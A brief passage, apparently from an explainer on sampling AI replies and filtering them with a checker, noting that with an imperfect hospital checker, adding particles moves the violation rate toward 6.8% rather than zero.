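All of these entries assume a checker that makes no mistakes. With the hospital's imperfect checker from the earlier example, adding particles moves the violation rate toward 6.8%, the rate for the first accepted reply, rather than toward zero.
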